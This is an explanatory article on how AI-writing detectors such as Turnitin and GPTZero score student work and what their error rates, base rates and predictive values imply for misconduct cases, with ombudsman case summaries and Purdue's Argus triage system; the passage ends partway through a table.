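# AI-detection scores in education: triage aids or automatic decisions

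## What a detection score is and how a school can use it

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or an AI system wrote a piece of text. Schools and universities run coursework through a detector, which gives each piece of work a number called the detection score. A score above a certain threshold is a flag. The vendor, the institution or the individual instructor may set the threshold. Turnitin, which had long sold plagiarism-checking software to schools, added an AI detector in April 2023. GPTZero, a newer company, sells one to school districts. More than 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 used a detector in the 2024–25 school year, according to a poll cited in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025).

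Vendors tell schools not to punish a student on the score alone. So after a flag, a person is supposed to look at other evidence before the school imposes any penalty.

### One essay, from flag to appeal

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, publishes summaries of complaints it has decided. One summary, in *AI and academic misconduct*, concerns a student with autism whose university alleged that large sections of an essay were AI-generated. The evidence included a detector's report. The student denied using AI and described their planning and notes. They could not attend the disciplinary panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement, so the panel worked from the written evidence and compared the essay with the student's other work. It found misconduct and gave a mark of zero, with any reassessment capped at a pass.

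The student appealed, saying that the software had also flagged an earlier essay of theirs and that the university had agreed they had not used AI in that case. The university rejected the appeal, but the OIA upheld the student's complaint. The OIA thought the panel had engaged with the essay and had not relied on the software alone. But it also thought the panel had not properly considered the student's planning and preparation, had not shared some of the evidence it relied on, and had not given sufficient reasons. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

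Institutions divide this process differently. *Role-specific guide to promoting academic integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct* (Awdry, 2026), written for the Australian regulator TEQSA, describes the usual roles. A marker reads the work and notices something odd. A detection score can be one such sign, but Awdry says it should not be the only evidence. The marker or an investigator may then ask the student how they produced the assignment and what they know about its content. If suspicion remains, the marker refers the case to an investigator, who gathers evidence and writes a neutral summary. A decision-maker, either one official or a committee, hears from the student, decides whether misconduct occurred and sets the outcome, which the student can appeal. Many cases end early because the institution offers teaching on academic skills instead of a penalty.

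Under Falmouth University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure* (2026), an assessor may invite the student to a viva or go directly to a formal stage, so a student might not get the early conversation. A viva is one form of oral check, in which staff question a student about submitted work to judge whether the student wrote it.

The OIA's *Academic Misconduct*, a page of tips for universities, explains that the burden of proof lies with the institution, which must prove the allegation. The student may offer notes and drafts but does not have to prove innocence. The usual standard is the balance of probabilities, which the institution meets when the evidence makes misconduct more likely than not. Awdry adds that a more serious penalty calls for stronger evidence.

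### How a detector arrives at its number

An AI detector is a classifier, a statistical model that sorts texts into classes, in this case human writing and AI output. The developer trains it on examples of both, adjusting the model until it separates the two as well as it can. The detector scores a new essay, often in segments, and combines the results into an overall figure. That figure is easy to misread because a percentage can stand for several different quantities.

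Turnitin's score is the percentage of sentences that its model labels "AI". Turnitin changed its model for English in October 2026, and the program now works roughly as follows. It first drops whatever it does not recognise as prose sentences, such as headings, lists, references, tables and code. An English submission must have at least 300 words left, which Turnitin calls qualifying text. The model then scores each sentence between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. It labels sentences over a threshold "AI" and all others "human".

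Suppose an essay has 80 qualifying sentences and 28 of them cross the threshold. Its score is 28/80, or 35%. This is the share of qualifying sentences that were flagged, which excludes text such as the bibliography and bullet points, and not the probability that the student used AI. The score also doesn't show how far each sentence was over the threshold, so 28 borderline sentences give the same result as 28 sentences far above it. The share is also an estimate, which may be too high for students who used AI a little and too low for those who used it heavily, according to a study of 81 essays described in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).

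For scores from 1% to 19%, Turnitin shows the instructor only an asterisk and highlights no sentences, because the company wants to avoid false alarms. In the essay above, 15 AI-labelled sentences would produce an asterisk, while 16 would produce "20%" and a highlighted report. The display rule therefore acts as a threshold, whatever the institution decides later. Students see the score only if an instructor downloads the report and shares it. Existing scores do not change when Turnitin changes its model, but resubmitting the same essay afterwards may produce a different percentage.

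GPTZero assigns a document to one of three classes (AI, Mixed or Human) and reports a probability, which is the model's confidence in that class for the text as a whole. "100% AI" therefore expresses full confidence that AI wrote the document; it is not a count of sentences. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of a human-written article that ChatGPT had polished, which scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. "Mixed" was the most likely class, but the model's confidence in it was not very high. A teacher used to Turnitin might misread the 4% as the share of the article that a machine wrote.

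Turnitin and GPTZero also differ in what they highlight. Turnitin highlights the passages that its model predicts AI wrote or modified. GPTZero's Advanced Scan highlights the sentences that most affected the overall result, using yellow for those that pushed it towards AI and green for those that pushed it towards human. The unhighlighted sentences still count towards the result.

In *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, on GPTZero's site, Adam explains that the company adopted three classes partly because, with only two, a score of 50% could mean either that the detector was unsure or that half the text was AI-generated. Adam also says that scores should be calibrated, meaning that if a detector gives many documents a score of 79%, it should be right on 79% of them. GPTZero adjusts its scores towards this, according to Adam, but perfect calibration is nearly impossible.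 Other detectors may not attempt it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a figure like "98% AI-generated" may be only a model score that the developer has rescaled to look like a probability or a share of the text.

A threshold turns a detection score into a flag, and any threshold produces mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written work that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written work that it flags, which Turnitin aims to keep under 1%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. An instructor looking at a flag wants to know the predictive value, which is the share of flagged work that is AI-written. This depends as much on the base rate, the share of all submitted work that is AI-written, as on the detector.

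### The contrast with plagiarism matching

Turnitin calculates its AI score independently of its older similarity score and from different kinds of evidence, though both appear in the same report and are easy to read in the same way. The similarity score is the percentage of a paper that matches text in Turnitin's database. It does not measure plagiarism, because correctly cited quotations and common phrases also raise it. Turnitin therefore says that a person must always review the matches.

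Each match from text-matching software leads to a source, so an instructor, a student or a panel member can compare the two passages, see whether the student quoted, copied or merely used a stock phrase, and spot any mistake the software made. In its guidance, the University of Georgia warns instructors that no AI-detection tool can supply a suspected source. Turnitin also cannot always give a reason for its detector's result. Its model learns many patterns jointly from training data, and the company says that simple explanations of individual predictions may not exist.

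In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) call the results of AI detection "unverifiable probabilistic estimates". Webb-Davies, in *The Question of AI Detection*, written for the University of Oxford's AI Competency Centre, concludes that a false positive looks exactly like a true one. This is true of a score by itself, but a school can still investigate who wrote an essay by examining drafts and version history, checking for invented references, and talking with the student. It can do this without knowing why the detector flagged the essay.

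### AI-written text and forbidden AI use

Even a correct score doesn't establish whether a student broke the rules, which is what the panel must decide. Schnell separates four claims that people often conflate: the text resembles machine output, a machine produced it, this student used AI, and this student broke the rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a detector can provide evidence only for the first two.

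The last step depends on the rules of the course. At the University of Georgia, students may not use AI unless the instructor explicitly authorises it, so the same AI-written paragraph can be acceptable in one course and misconduct in another. The number of flagged papers therefore doesn't show how many students cheated. Turnitin announced in 2023 that 10.3% of the first 65 million papers it had checked contained at least 20% AI-written text, but it left educators to decide whether that use was acceptable (Campus Technology, *Turnitin AI Detection Rates*, 2023).

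Webb-Davies uses two imaginary students to show that AI-generated wording can be a poor guide to misconduct. One dictates sophisticated ideas of their own to an AI tool, which helps with phrasing, grammar and structure. The other asks AI for the ideas, arguments and sources, and rewrites them uncritically in their own words. A detector that works perfectly might well flag the first student's work and pass the second's. Whether that is the right result depends on whether the assignment was meant to test writing or thinking.

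Editing software raises the same difficulty. Turnitin says that its detector mostly ignores Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections but will probably flag text from Grammarly's generative features. In a second complaint, the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student whose coursework Turnitin had flagged. The student said that they had used Grammarly and had believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The university gave a mark of zero after a viva and rejected the student's appeal. The OIA found that it had not meaningfully considered the point about Grammarly. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because the dispute was partly about what the rules permitted. The OIA's *Casework Note* says that the university is responsible for making that clear.

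### Ignoring the score, triage and automatic decision

A school can ignore scores, either by not buying a detector or by giving its output no weight. Oxford does not endorse any detector for academic decisions. In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a Boise State University committee similarly saw too little value in the tools to justify adopting them or using their output as evidence of misconduct. Markers at such institutions can still act on a suspicion, but it has to come from something other than a detection score.

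Triage means using scores only to choose which work a person examines more closely. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* sets out a strict version for staff, in which a high score is not grounds even for an allegation. Staff must first find other evidence, such as false references, a marked difference from the student's previous work or unusual file metadata. In the meantime, they may talk to the student without making an accusation. NPR describes a looser version, used by an Ohio high-school teacher who runs every essay through GPTZero and looks further when the result is above 50%. He checks the revision history for time spent and edits made, and if there is little of either, he asks the student about it. Even under triage, the score still determines whose work gets no second look.

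An automatic decision is a penalty or finding that follows from the score. NPR also describes a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teacher sent her a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about music. If that figure was a probability, AI use was less likely than not. The student denied using AI and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher, who later said they had never seen her message, did not reply and lowered her grade. After meeting her mother in November, the teacher no longer believed that the student had used AI.

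A teacher or panel changes the grade, not Turnitin or GPTZero, so even an automatic decision will nearly always have a person's name on it. A school can better distinguish triage from an automatic decision by asking whether anything the person examined could have changed the outcome. According to NPR, the Maryland teacher examined only the score before lowering the grade. The autistic student's case is harder to classify. The panel read the essay and compared it with other work, which is real review, but it did not properly consider the planning and preparation, the material most likely to contradict the detector.

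A third complaint in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* is harder still. Turnitin had flagged a postgraduate's essay, which also contained references that appeared to be invented. The student supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university upheld the allegation anyway, mainly because of the references, and gave so little reasoning that the OIA could not tell why it had found the student's evidence unpersuasive. Without fuller written reasons, outsiders could not know whether staff had studied the drafts carefully and rejected them for good reasons, or had let the flag and the references decide the case. The university later offered to reconsider it.

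## How much a flag proves: error rates and base rates

When a detector's flag is the only evidence, the probability that AI wrote the essay depends on the detector's false positive rate, its true positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of essays written by AI. Researchers can measure the first two by testing the detector on texts whose origin they know. The base rate is harder to find, because students who use AI against the rules rarely say so.

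### False positives on writing of known origin

To count false positives, researchers need writing that certainly contains no AI text, so that any flag is a mistake. They usually use writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Turnitin, for example, tested its detector on 700,000 papers from before 2019, as Bassett and colleagues note.

Error rates vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers of English. They came from a professional editing service that had kept each manuscript in two versions, before and after a native speaker edited it. On the unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for Log-rank. Four of the detectors, including Log-rank, measure how easily a language model could have predicted a text's words,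 and all four flagged at least 99.8% of these manuscripts.

These results don't show that a school's detector might flag every honest student, because Park and colleagues tested no commercial products. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them, so a program that flagged everything might have done better with a threshold chosen for it. The 0.0% false positive rate for Binoculars is also hard to interpret, because they had no AI-written texts for comparison and a program that never flags anything would have the same rate.

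The effect of editing is more informative, since the author and the content stay the same. A detector called MAGE flagged 16.7% of the unedited manuscripts and 7.6% of the edited ones, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% and 31.6%. The more the editor had changed, the further the scores tended to move. So at least some detectors respond to polish as well as to whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and the direction of the effect depends on the detector.

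Commercial detectors have done much better on old writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five or more essays. They treated the essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the applicants in those years, and Pangram, another commercial detector, did so for 0.3%. The rates per essay were lower still. For GPTZero, however, they counted only "AI" labels reported with high confidence. When they also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. The lower rate therefore doesn't apply to an instructor who treats any hint of AI as a flag.

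Smaller tests point the same way. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, and neither program flagged any. Luckhurst (2026) reports that Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays in the 81-essay study that found Turnitin's percentages unreliable for partly AI-written work. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) summarises a test by Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2026) of Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram on 160 documents of known origin, including 40 graduate theses from before ChatGPT. Turnitin gave three of the theses an asterisk, its sign for a low score, and the highest other score from any detector was 5%. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues still advise against using such tools as the only evidence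 in a high-stakes decision.

A detector can make no errors on a small sample and still have a substantial false positive rate. If its rate were 5%, it would have about a 13% chance of flagging none of 40 human-written documents. If its rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of flagging none of 306, so the result on the 306 abstracts is better evidence that the rate is very low, at least for abstracts.

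A detector's accuracy also depends on the length of the text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited three commercial detectors, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram, and an open-source one, RoBERTa. The Decoder reports that they used 1,992 human-written passages, including reviews, news articles and résumés, and AI-written counterparts from four models. According to Chicago Booth, the commercial detectors performed reasonably well on medium-length and long passages but were less accurate on those under 50 words. RoBERTa's performance was often close to chance.

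These error rates may not hold for a school's own students. For *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a simple detector on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction. On new texts of the same kinds, it was right 99.2% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1%, but it flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. Commercial detectors learn from far more varied text, so they are probably less prone to this problem, but a rate measured on essays could still be wrong for lab reports or reflective journals.

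Bassett and colleagues suggest that students, who now read a great deal of AI-written text, may have started to write like it. If so, a test on papers from 2018 would understate the number of false positives today. Karr and colleagues' results on newer abstracts are consistent with this, though they don't establish it. Of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology abstracts. Since neither program had flagged any of the older theology abstracts, the discipline's traditional style can't fully explain the difference. Either theologians have taken up AI more than chemists have, or their own prose has become more like AI's, or both. Nobody can tell which from the abstracts, so Karr and colleagues call these results flag rates, not false positive rates.

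### AI-written work that detectors miss

The true positive rate is less stable, because it depends on which AI system the student used and on any later changes to the text. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model write a new abstract from the body of a paper, Pangram flagged about 97% of the results and GPTZero about 85%. When the model only reworded an existing abstract to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Whether a school should count those flags as successes depends on whether it allows that kind of help.

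In Van Vlasselaer and colleagues' test, most of the programs had the most trouble with documents written entirely by AI. These 40 papers came from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which was more advanced than the model behind the test's other AI text. Pangram rated them 86% AI-written on average, GPTZero and Copyleaks averaged 14%, and Turnitin gave none a score of 20% or more. Turnitin has since changed its model for English, so its result may no longer hold, but it shows how text from a new writing tool can get past a detector that still catches text from older tools. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, therefore holds that developers must keep checking their detectors against new models.

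Detectors also catch less AI text when it imitates an author's style or has been deliberately disguised. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai in 2026, and all three caught almost all plain AI text. When the model copied a particular author's style, they missed up to one text in five, The Decoder reports. Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of them.

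A low score is poor evidence that a student wrote the work. Suppose that AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays and that the false positive rate is 1%. If the detector catches 90% of the AI-written essays, about 4% of the unflagged ones are AI-written. If it catches only half, about 18% are.

### Non-native and autistic writers

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the American ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (Liang, 2025) reports that 97.8% of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors.

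Liang and colleagues' explanation was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Writers with a limited vocabulary choose more predictable words, so their writing has low perplexity, as AI text also tends to. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. But the two groups of writers differed in age and writing task as well as first language, a criticism Park and colleagues make of such comparisons in general.

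Later tests have mostly failed to find the gap. Al Ali and colleagues tried three types of detector, one of them commercial, on Czech essays and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Non-native Czech was less predictable than native Czech, apparently because learners make many grammatical errors in a language with complicated word endings, and misspelt words are hard for a language model to predict. The Czech results are therefore weak evidence about English. In English, Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or among those who had taken a language test. They had so few false positives that they could have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as the 2023 gap. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), Turnitin has reported a significant difference only for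 texts below its 300-word minimum, though Turnitin was assessing its own product.

So the 61.3% is a poor guide to how a current commercial detector handles a full-length English essay, though people still quote it widely. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, presents the bias as well established. It also describes a complaint in which the OIA found that a university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. That criticism holds whether or not research confirms the bias.

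Non-native writers may also face more flags because they have more use for permitted AI help. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark in the Classroom*, simulated a course that allows AI to correct grammar but not to write content. Unlike ordinary detectors, their method looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company can build into its model's output. At their threshold, it flagged 4% of untouched human essays and 25.5% of essays with only permitted corrections. The AI model changed more in the non-native writers' essays, which left a stronger watermark, so a single threshold for everyone would wrongly flag more of them.

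Xie and colleagues propose setting the threshold using essays that followed the rules. For each new essay, the instructor counts how many of those show a watermark at least as strong. If 4 out of 199 do, the figure is (4 + 1) / (199 + 1), or 2.5%. The instructor flags the essay only if this figure is 5% or less, which keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% as long as the new essays resemble the old ones. For a small group, such as the non-native speakers in a class, the instructor can include essays from everyone else and give more weight to those typical of the group. The principle isn't specific to watermarks, so a school could check an ordinary detector the same way, using work its students wrote under supervision.

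Evidence about autistic writers is thinner. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they kept only the longer posts and cut each to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small. Chambers and Kelley could only guess which writers were autistic from their choice of forum, and the detector predates ChatGPT. These results are a reason to test current products on autistic students' writing.

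### From error rates to predictive value

Bayes' rule combines the two rates with the base rate:

predictive value = (base rate × true positive rate) / (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The formula divides the share of all essays that are both AI-written and flagged by the share of all essays that are flagged, rightly or wrongly.

Bassett and colleagues use the example of 1,000 essays and a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the base rate is 10%, AI wrote 100 of the essays and students wrote 900. The detector flags 90 of the AI-written essays and 9 of the students' essays. Of these 99 flags, 90 are right, so the predictive value is 90/99, or 90.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, and its last column uses a false positive rate of 10% instead.

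| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags (rate of 1%) | Predictive value | Predictive value if the false positive rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 47.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 270 | 7 | 97.5% | 79.4% |
| 50% | 450 | 5 | 98.9% | 90.0% |

The chance that a flag is right depends on the share of essays that are AI-written as well as on the detector's error rates. With this detector, a flag is about 99% likely to be right when half of the essays are AI-written, but slightly more likely to be wrong than right when 1% are. People often overlook this and read a false positive rate of 1% as a 99% chance that any given flag is right. Even a high predictive value doesn't settle whether a flag amounts to proof, which is a legal question.

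The last column matters for any group whose writing the detector often misjudges. Suppose a university's overall false positive rate is close to 1% but is 10% for one small group of students. At a base rate of 10%, 1,000 essays from that group produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, a predictive value of 50%. An instructor should give the same score much less weight when the student belongs to this group, but the score report would not include the group's higher false positive rate.

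The same rule is shorter in odds form. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 90% divided by 1%, or 90. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 that AI wrote the essay. Multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is 90.9% again. For the group with a false positive rate of 10%, the likelihood ratio is only 9, so the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. An investigator can then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of later evidence, such as an oral check, if that evidence is independent of the flag.

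A second detector usually isn't independent of the first. If two detectors each had a likelihood ratio of 90 and made unrelated mistakes, agreement between them would be very strong evidence. But detectors can go wrong on the same essays. In 2023, all seven detectors in one test wrongly flagged the same 18. Bassett and colleagues compare using several detectors to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis. The comparison is too harsh for detectors that do well on texts of known origin, but they are right that agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

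The odds form also shows that the false positive rate is the one a school most needs to get right. If a vendor reports a rate of 1% but the actual rate is 2%, the likelihood ratio halves, and a flag is weaker evidence than the school believes. The true positive rate would have to fall from 90% to 45% to have the same effect.

### What widespread AI use does to honest students

As more students use AI, each flag becomes more credible. With the same detector, raising the base rate in the example from 10% to 50% increases the predictive value from 90.9% to 98.9%, because there are more AI-written essays to catch and fewer honest ones to flag by mistake.

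An honest student gains nothing when most flags are correct. Their chance of a false flag on a given essay is still 1%, however many classmates use AI. Once flagged, they are worse off, because a panel that knows 450 of 455 flags are right has good reason, on the flag alone, to doubt the five students who truthfully deny using AI.

The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student submits. If each essay has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, a student who submits 20 has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that misclassifies a student's habitual style as AI is likely to do so again. False flags will therefore affect fewer students, but some of them repeatedly. This may have happened to the autistic student whose complaint the OIA upheld, since software had also flagged an earlier essay that the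 university accepted was the student's own.

HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* advises institutions to publish the false positive rate they assume and to interpret it using their own number of submissions and share of international students. At a 1% false positive rate, a university that receives 100,000 human-written essays a year should expect about 1,000 false flags.

### Estimating the base rate

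Bassett and colleagues object that the base rate "cannot be known", so nobody can calculate the predictive value in practice, and a detection score can never show that misconduct is more likely than not. They are right that no school knows its base rate exactly, but a school can try a range of values and see how much the predictive value changes. With a false positive rate of 1%, any base rate between 10% and 50% gives a predictive value between 91% and 99%. With a false positive rate of 10%, the same range gives predictive values from 50% to 90%, so uncertainty about the base rate matters a good deal.

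Some of the evidence for a reasonable range of base rates doesn't come from detectors. Isley and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used AI for help with their personal essays. A fifth of those, or 6% of all applicants, had used it to produce a final draft. Applicants may under-report AI use, and the survey is old. Isley and colleagues also cite an analysis of language patterns in application essays to an engineering school, which put the share of AI-like text at 8% to 10% in the year after ChatGPT's release.

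Newer and larger figures come from detectors. Turnitin (2026) announced that 14.8% of English submissions between October 2025 and February 2026 were at least 80% AI-written, up from 3.3% in 2023. In *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, Jha (2026) reports that Turnitin rated 10% of submissions as more than 80% AI-written and 53.6% as containing some AI text. So the base rate can vary fivefold depending on how much AI text an essay must contain to be counted. As Jha points out, none of these figures is an estimate of cheating.

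Using such figures to judge the detector's own flags is circular. Turnitin's 14.8% is the share of essays flagged, counting a score of 80% or more as a flag, and it includes both correct and false flags. That share is consistent with very different base rates and predictive values. If the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%, it implies a base rate of 15.5% and a predictive value of 94%. If the false positive rate is 10% instead, it implies a base rate of 6% and a predictive value of 36%.

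Comparing flag rates over time can partly separate AI use from false positives. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 had at least one essay that GPTZero labelled AI-written, although the programme forbade it. The same detector had flagged under 1% of applicants before ChatGPT, so a constant rate of false positives can't explain the rise. Changes in how people write might explain some of it, but hardly most. Each applicant wrote several essays, so the share of essays flagged is probably lower than 56%.

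The flagged share also limits what proportion of flags can be false, which partly answers Bassett and colleagues. False flags can't make up a larger share of all submissions than the false positive rate. If that rate is 1% and the detector flags 14.8% of submissions, then at most 1/14.8 of the flags, or about 7%, are false, whatever the base rate is. In a course where the detector flags only 2% of essays, up to half of the flags could be false. In a small class, chance could make the result better or worse. A school knows how many essays its detector flags, but not the false positive rate for its own students' current writing. Bassett and colleagues' doubt about testing on old papers is therefore a more serious objection than the unknown base rate.

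A school that chooses a base rate must also decide which students it should cover. In 2025, 69.3% of the international applicants in Isley and colleagues' data had an AI-written essay, against 38.6% of the domestic ones. Applying Bayes' rule with these separate rates would make the same flag count more heavily against an international student. A panel that did this would be treating nationality as evidence of misconduct, a hazard Topaz and Bahl warn of in any procedure that acts on aggregate patterns. A base rate for the assignment, such as an unsupervised essay in a first-year course, avoids this problem because it is the same for every student who did the assignment.

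## The case for using scores as triage, and the case against

Even a good detector flags some honest students, so vendors tell schools to treat a flag as a reason to look further, not as a verdict. Turnitin warns in *Using the AI Writing Report* that the detector can be wrong and that its result should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student". GPTZero gives a broader warning that its results "should not be used to punish students", and says teachers should treat them as one of many pieces of information about a student's work.

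Universities often repeat this advice. The University of Wisconsin-Whitewater (2026) calls AI detection "one data point, not confirmation". The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* describes the detector's result as "a prompt for further investigation". Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* reproduces Turnitin's warning almost word for word.

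### Why triage became the standard advice

The main reason to use scores only as triage is that a false accusation usually does more harm than a missed case. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, argue that a student who gets away with using AI harms only their own learning, while a false accusation can have lasting effects on a student's record and wellbeing. They understate the harm of missed cases, since an undeserved mark can take a prize or a place from someone else, and employers rely on the degree. Still, few people would consider the two mistakes equally bad.

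Suppose that punishing an honest student is ten times as bad as missing a student who cheated, and let p be the probability that a particular student used AI against the rules. The expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from punishing and p from doing nothing, so punishing is the better choice only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A closer look has much smaller downsides. If these, including the worry it causes the student, are a tenth as bad as a missed case, and the closer look reliably reveals the truth, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 10%. A flag that is right half the time would easily justify a closer look but not a penalty. This reasoning depends on the closer look being informative and having only small downsides.

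Triage also saves time. An official at Broward County's school district in Florida told NPR that Turnitin's tool is valuable because it quickly scans work for suspected AI use. The district, which has more than 230,000 students, is paying Turnitin over $550,000 for three years, or about 80 cents per student per year. Staff who start with flagged essays also find far more AI use than staff who pick essays at random.

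Another objection is that a detection score, unlike a plagiarism match, doesn't lead to a source that anyone can check. Smith replies in *One size does not fit all*, on Turnitin's site, that this makes little difference if teachers use the score as intended, as "a single data point". That is a fair reply for triage, because teachers don't need proof to look at an essay. It fails when they use the score as evidence against a student, because the student has nothing specific to rebut.

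The advice also shifts responsibility from the vendor to the user. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* states that the company does not determine whether misconduct occurred and that the instructor makes the final decision. School districts can similarly shift responsibility to teachers. In the Maryland case, the district told NPR that the teacher had used a detector on their own and that staff training advised against relying on such tools.

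A good argument for leaving the decision to the teacher is that the teacher knows the student and the assignment. But a teacher can't easily judge a detector's error rate. Turnitin warns against using the score as the "sole basis" for a decision without specifying how much other evidence is enough, so almost any addition, even a second detector's score, would satisfy the warning.

GPTZero's *I'm an educator who has found AI-generated text by my students* recommends asking the student to show their understanding under supervision, asking for drafts or notes, and looking for a long-term pattern of AI-generated text. Such a pattern can mislead if it consists only of earlier flags, which may all be the same mistake repeated.

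Chechitelli (2025), Turnitin's chief product officer, also values detectors as a deterrent. *AI detection is about transparency, not perfection* argues that students who know their school uses one must weigh the risk of using AI when it isn't allowed. Deterrence is in tension with the advice to treat a score as the start of a friendly conversation, since a detector deters students only if they expect a flag to have unpleasant consequences.

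### Argus, a triage system for programming homework

Racovan and colleagues give the fullest account of triage in practice. They built Argus, a program for a C programming course at Purdue University in Indiana. Students write their code on a university server, and the course tells them that the server saves a copy each time they compile and test it. In spring 2026, each submitted assignment had an average of about 49 saved versions. Argus analyses this whole history as well as the finished code.

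Argus looks for features of C that the course has not taught and for styles that break the course's conventions. For example, AI models often produce inline functions, which professional programmers use to make code run faster but which the homework doesn't need. Argus also looks for comments that mention an AI model by name, which students sometimes paste in by mistake. Each indicator counts for more if it appears often in the student's code and if staff often saw it when they gave old assignments to AI models. It counts for less if many students in the class share it, so a feature that the assignment requires has no effect.

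Argus also adds points if the student finished unusually fast for an assignment of that length, or if at least 30 new lines appeared at a rate of 15 or more a minute, which suggests pasting. Staff use the total, called the H-score, to rank students for review. It is neither a probability nor a share of the code, and they never treat a high H-score as evidence of misconduct.

In spring 2026, three staff members reviewed the 300 students with the highest overall H-scores, plus anyone in the top 150 for a single assignment. Each reviewer judged the students independently, and the three then met to agree on which cases to pursue, giving students the benefit of the doubt. This took each reviewer about eight hours, with a median of roughly 1.5 minutes per student. Clear cases often took less than a minute, and borderline ones took five minutes or more.

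Without Argus, reading a student's history took at least ten minutes. At that rate, one person would need nearly 100 hours to read the histories of the 584 students who took the first midterm. Three people could divide the class and spend about 32 hours each, which is heavy but feasible.

Staff cleared 4 of the top 150 students after finding innocent explanations, such as text pasted from the assignment description or signs of earlier programming experience. They judged the evidence strong enough to pursue 267 (45.7%) of the 584 students who took the first midterm.

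The three reviewers may have cleared so few of the top 150 because the ranking was very good, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 90 seconds, a reviewer can check the passages that Argus highlights, but can hardly search 13 assignments for evidence in the student's favour. The reviewers also saw the same ranking and highlights, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. But they were not simply approving every name. They reviewed at least 300 students and pursued 267, so they probably cleared around 30 or more, mostly from lower in the ranking.

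Purdue could test its reviewers by mixing in histories from 2020, before students had AI assistants, and counting how many of those students the reviewers wanted to pursue. Racovan and colleagues ran Argus on earlier years, but nobody reviewed the results by hand.

They compared H-scores with results in supervised written exams, which students took without notes. The table gives the average H-score for each spring and the correlation between H-scores and exam results. A negative correlation means that students with higher H-scores tended to do worse in the exams.

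| Spring | Average H-score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | +0.161 (one exam only) |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
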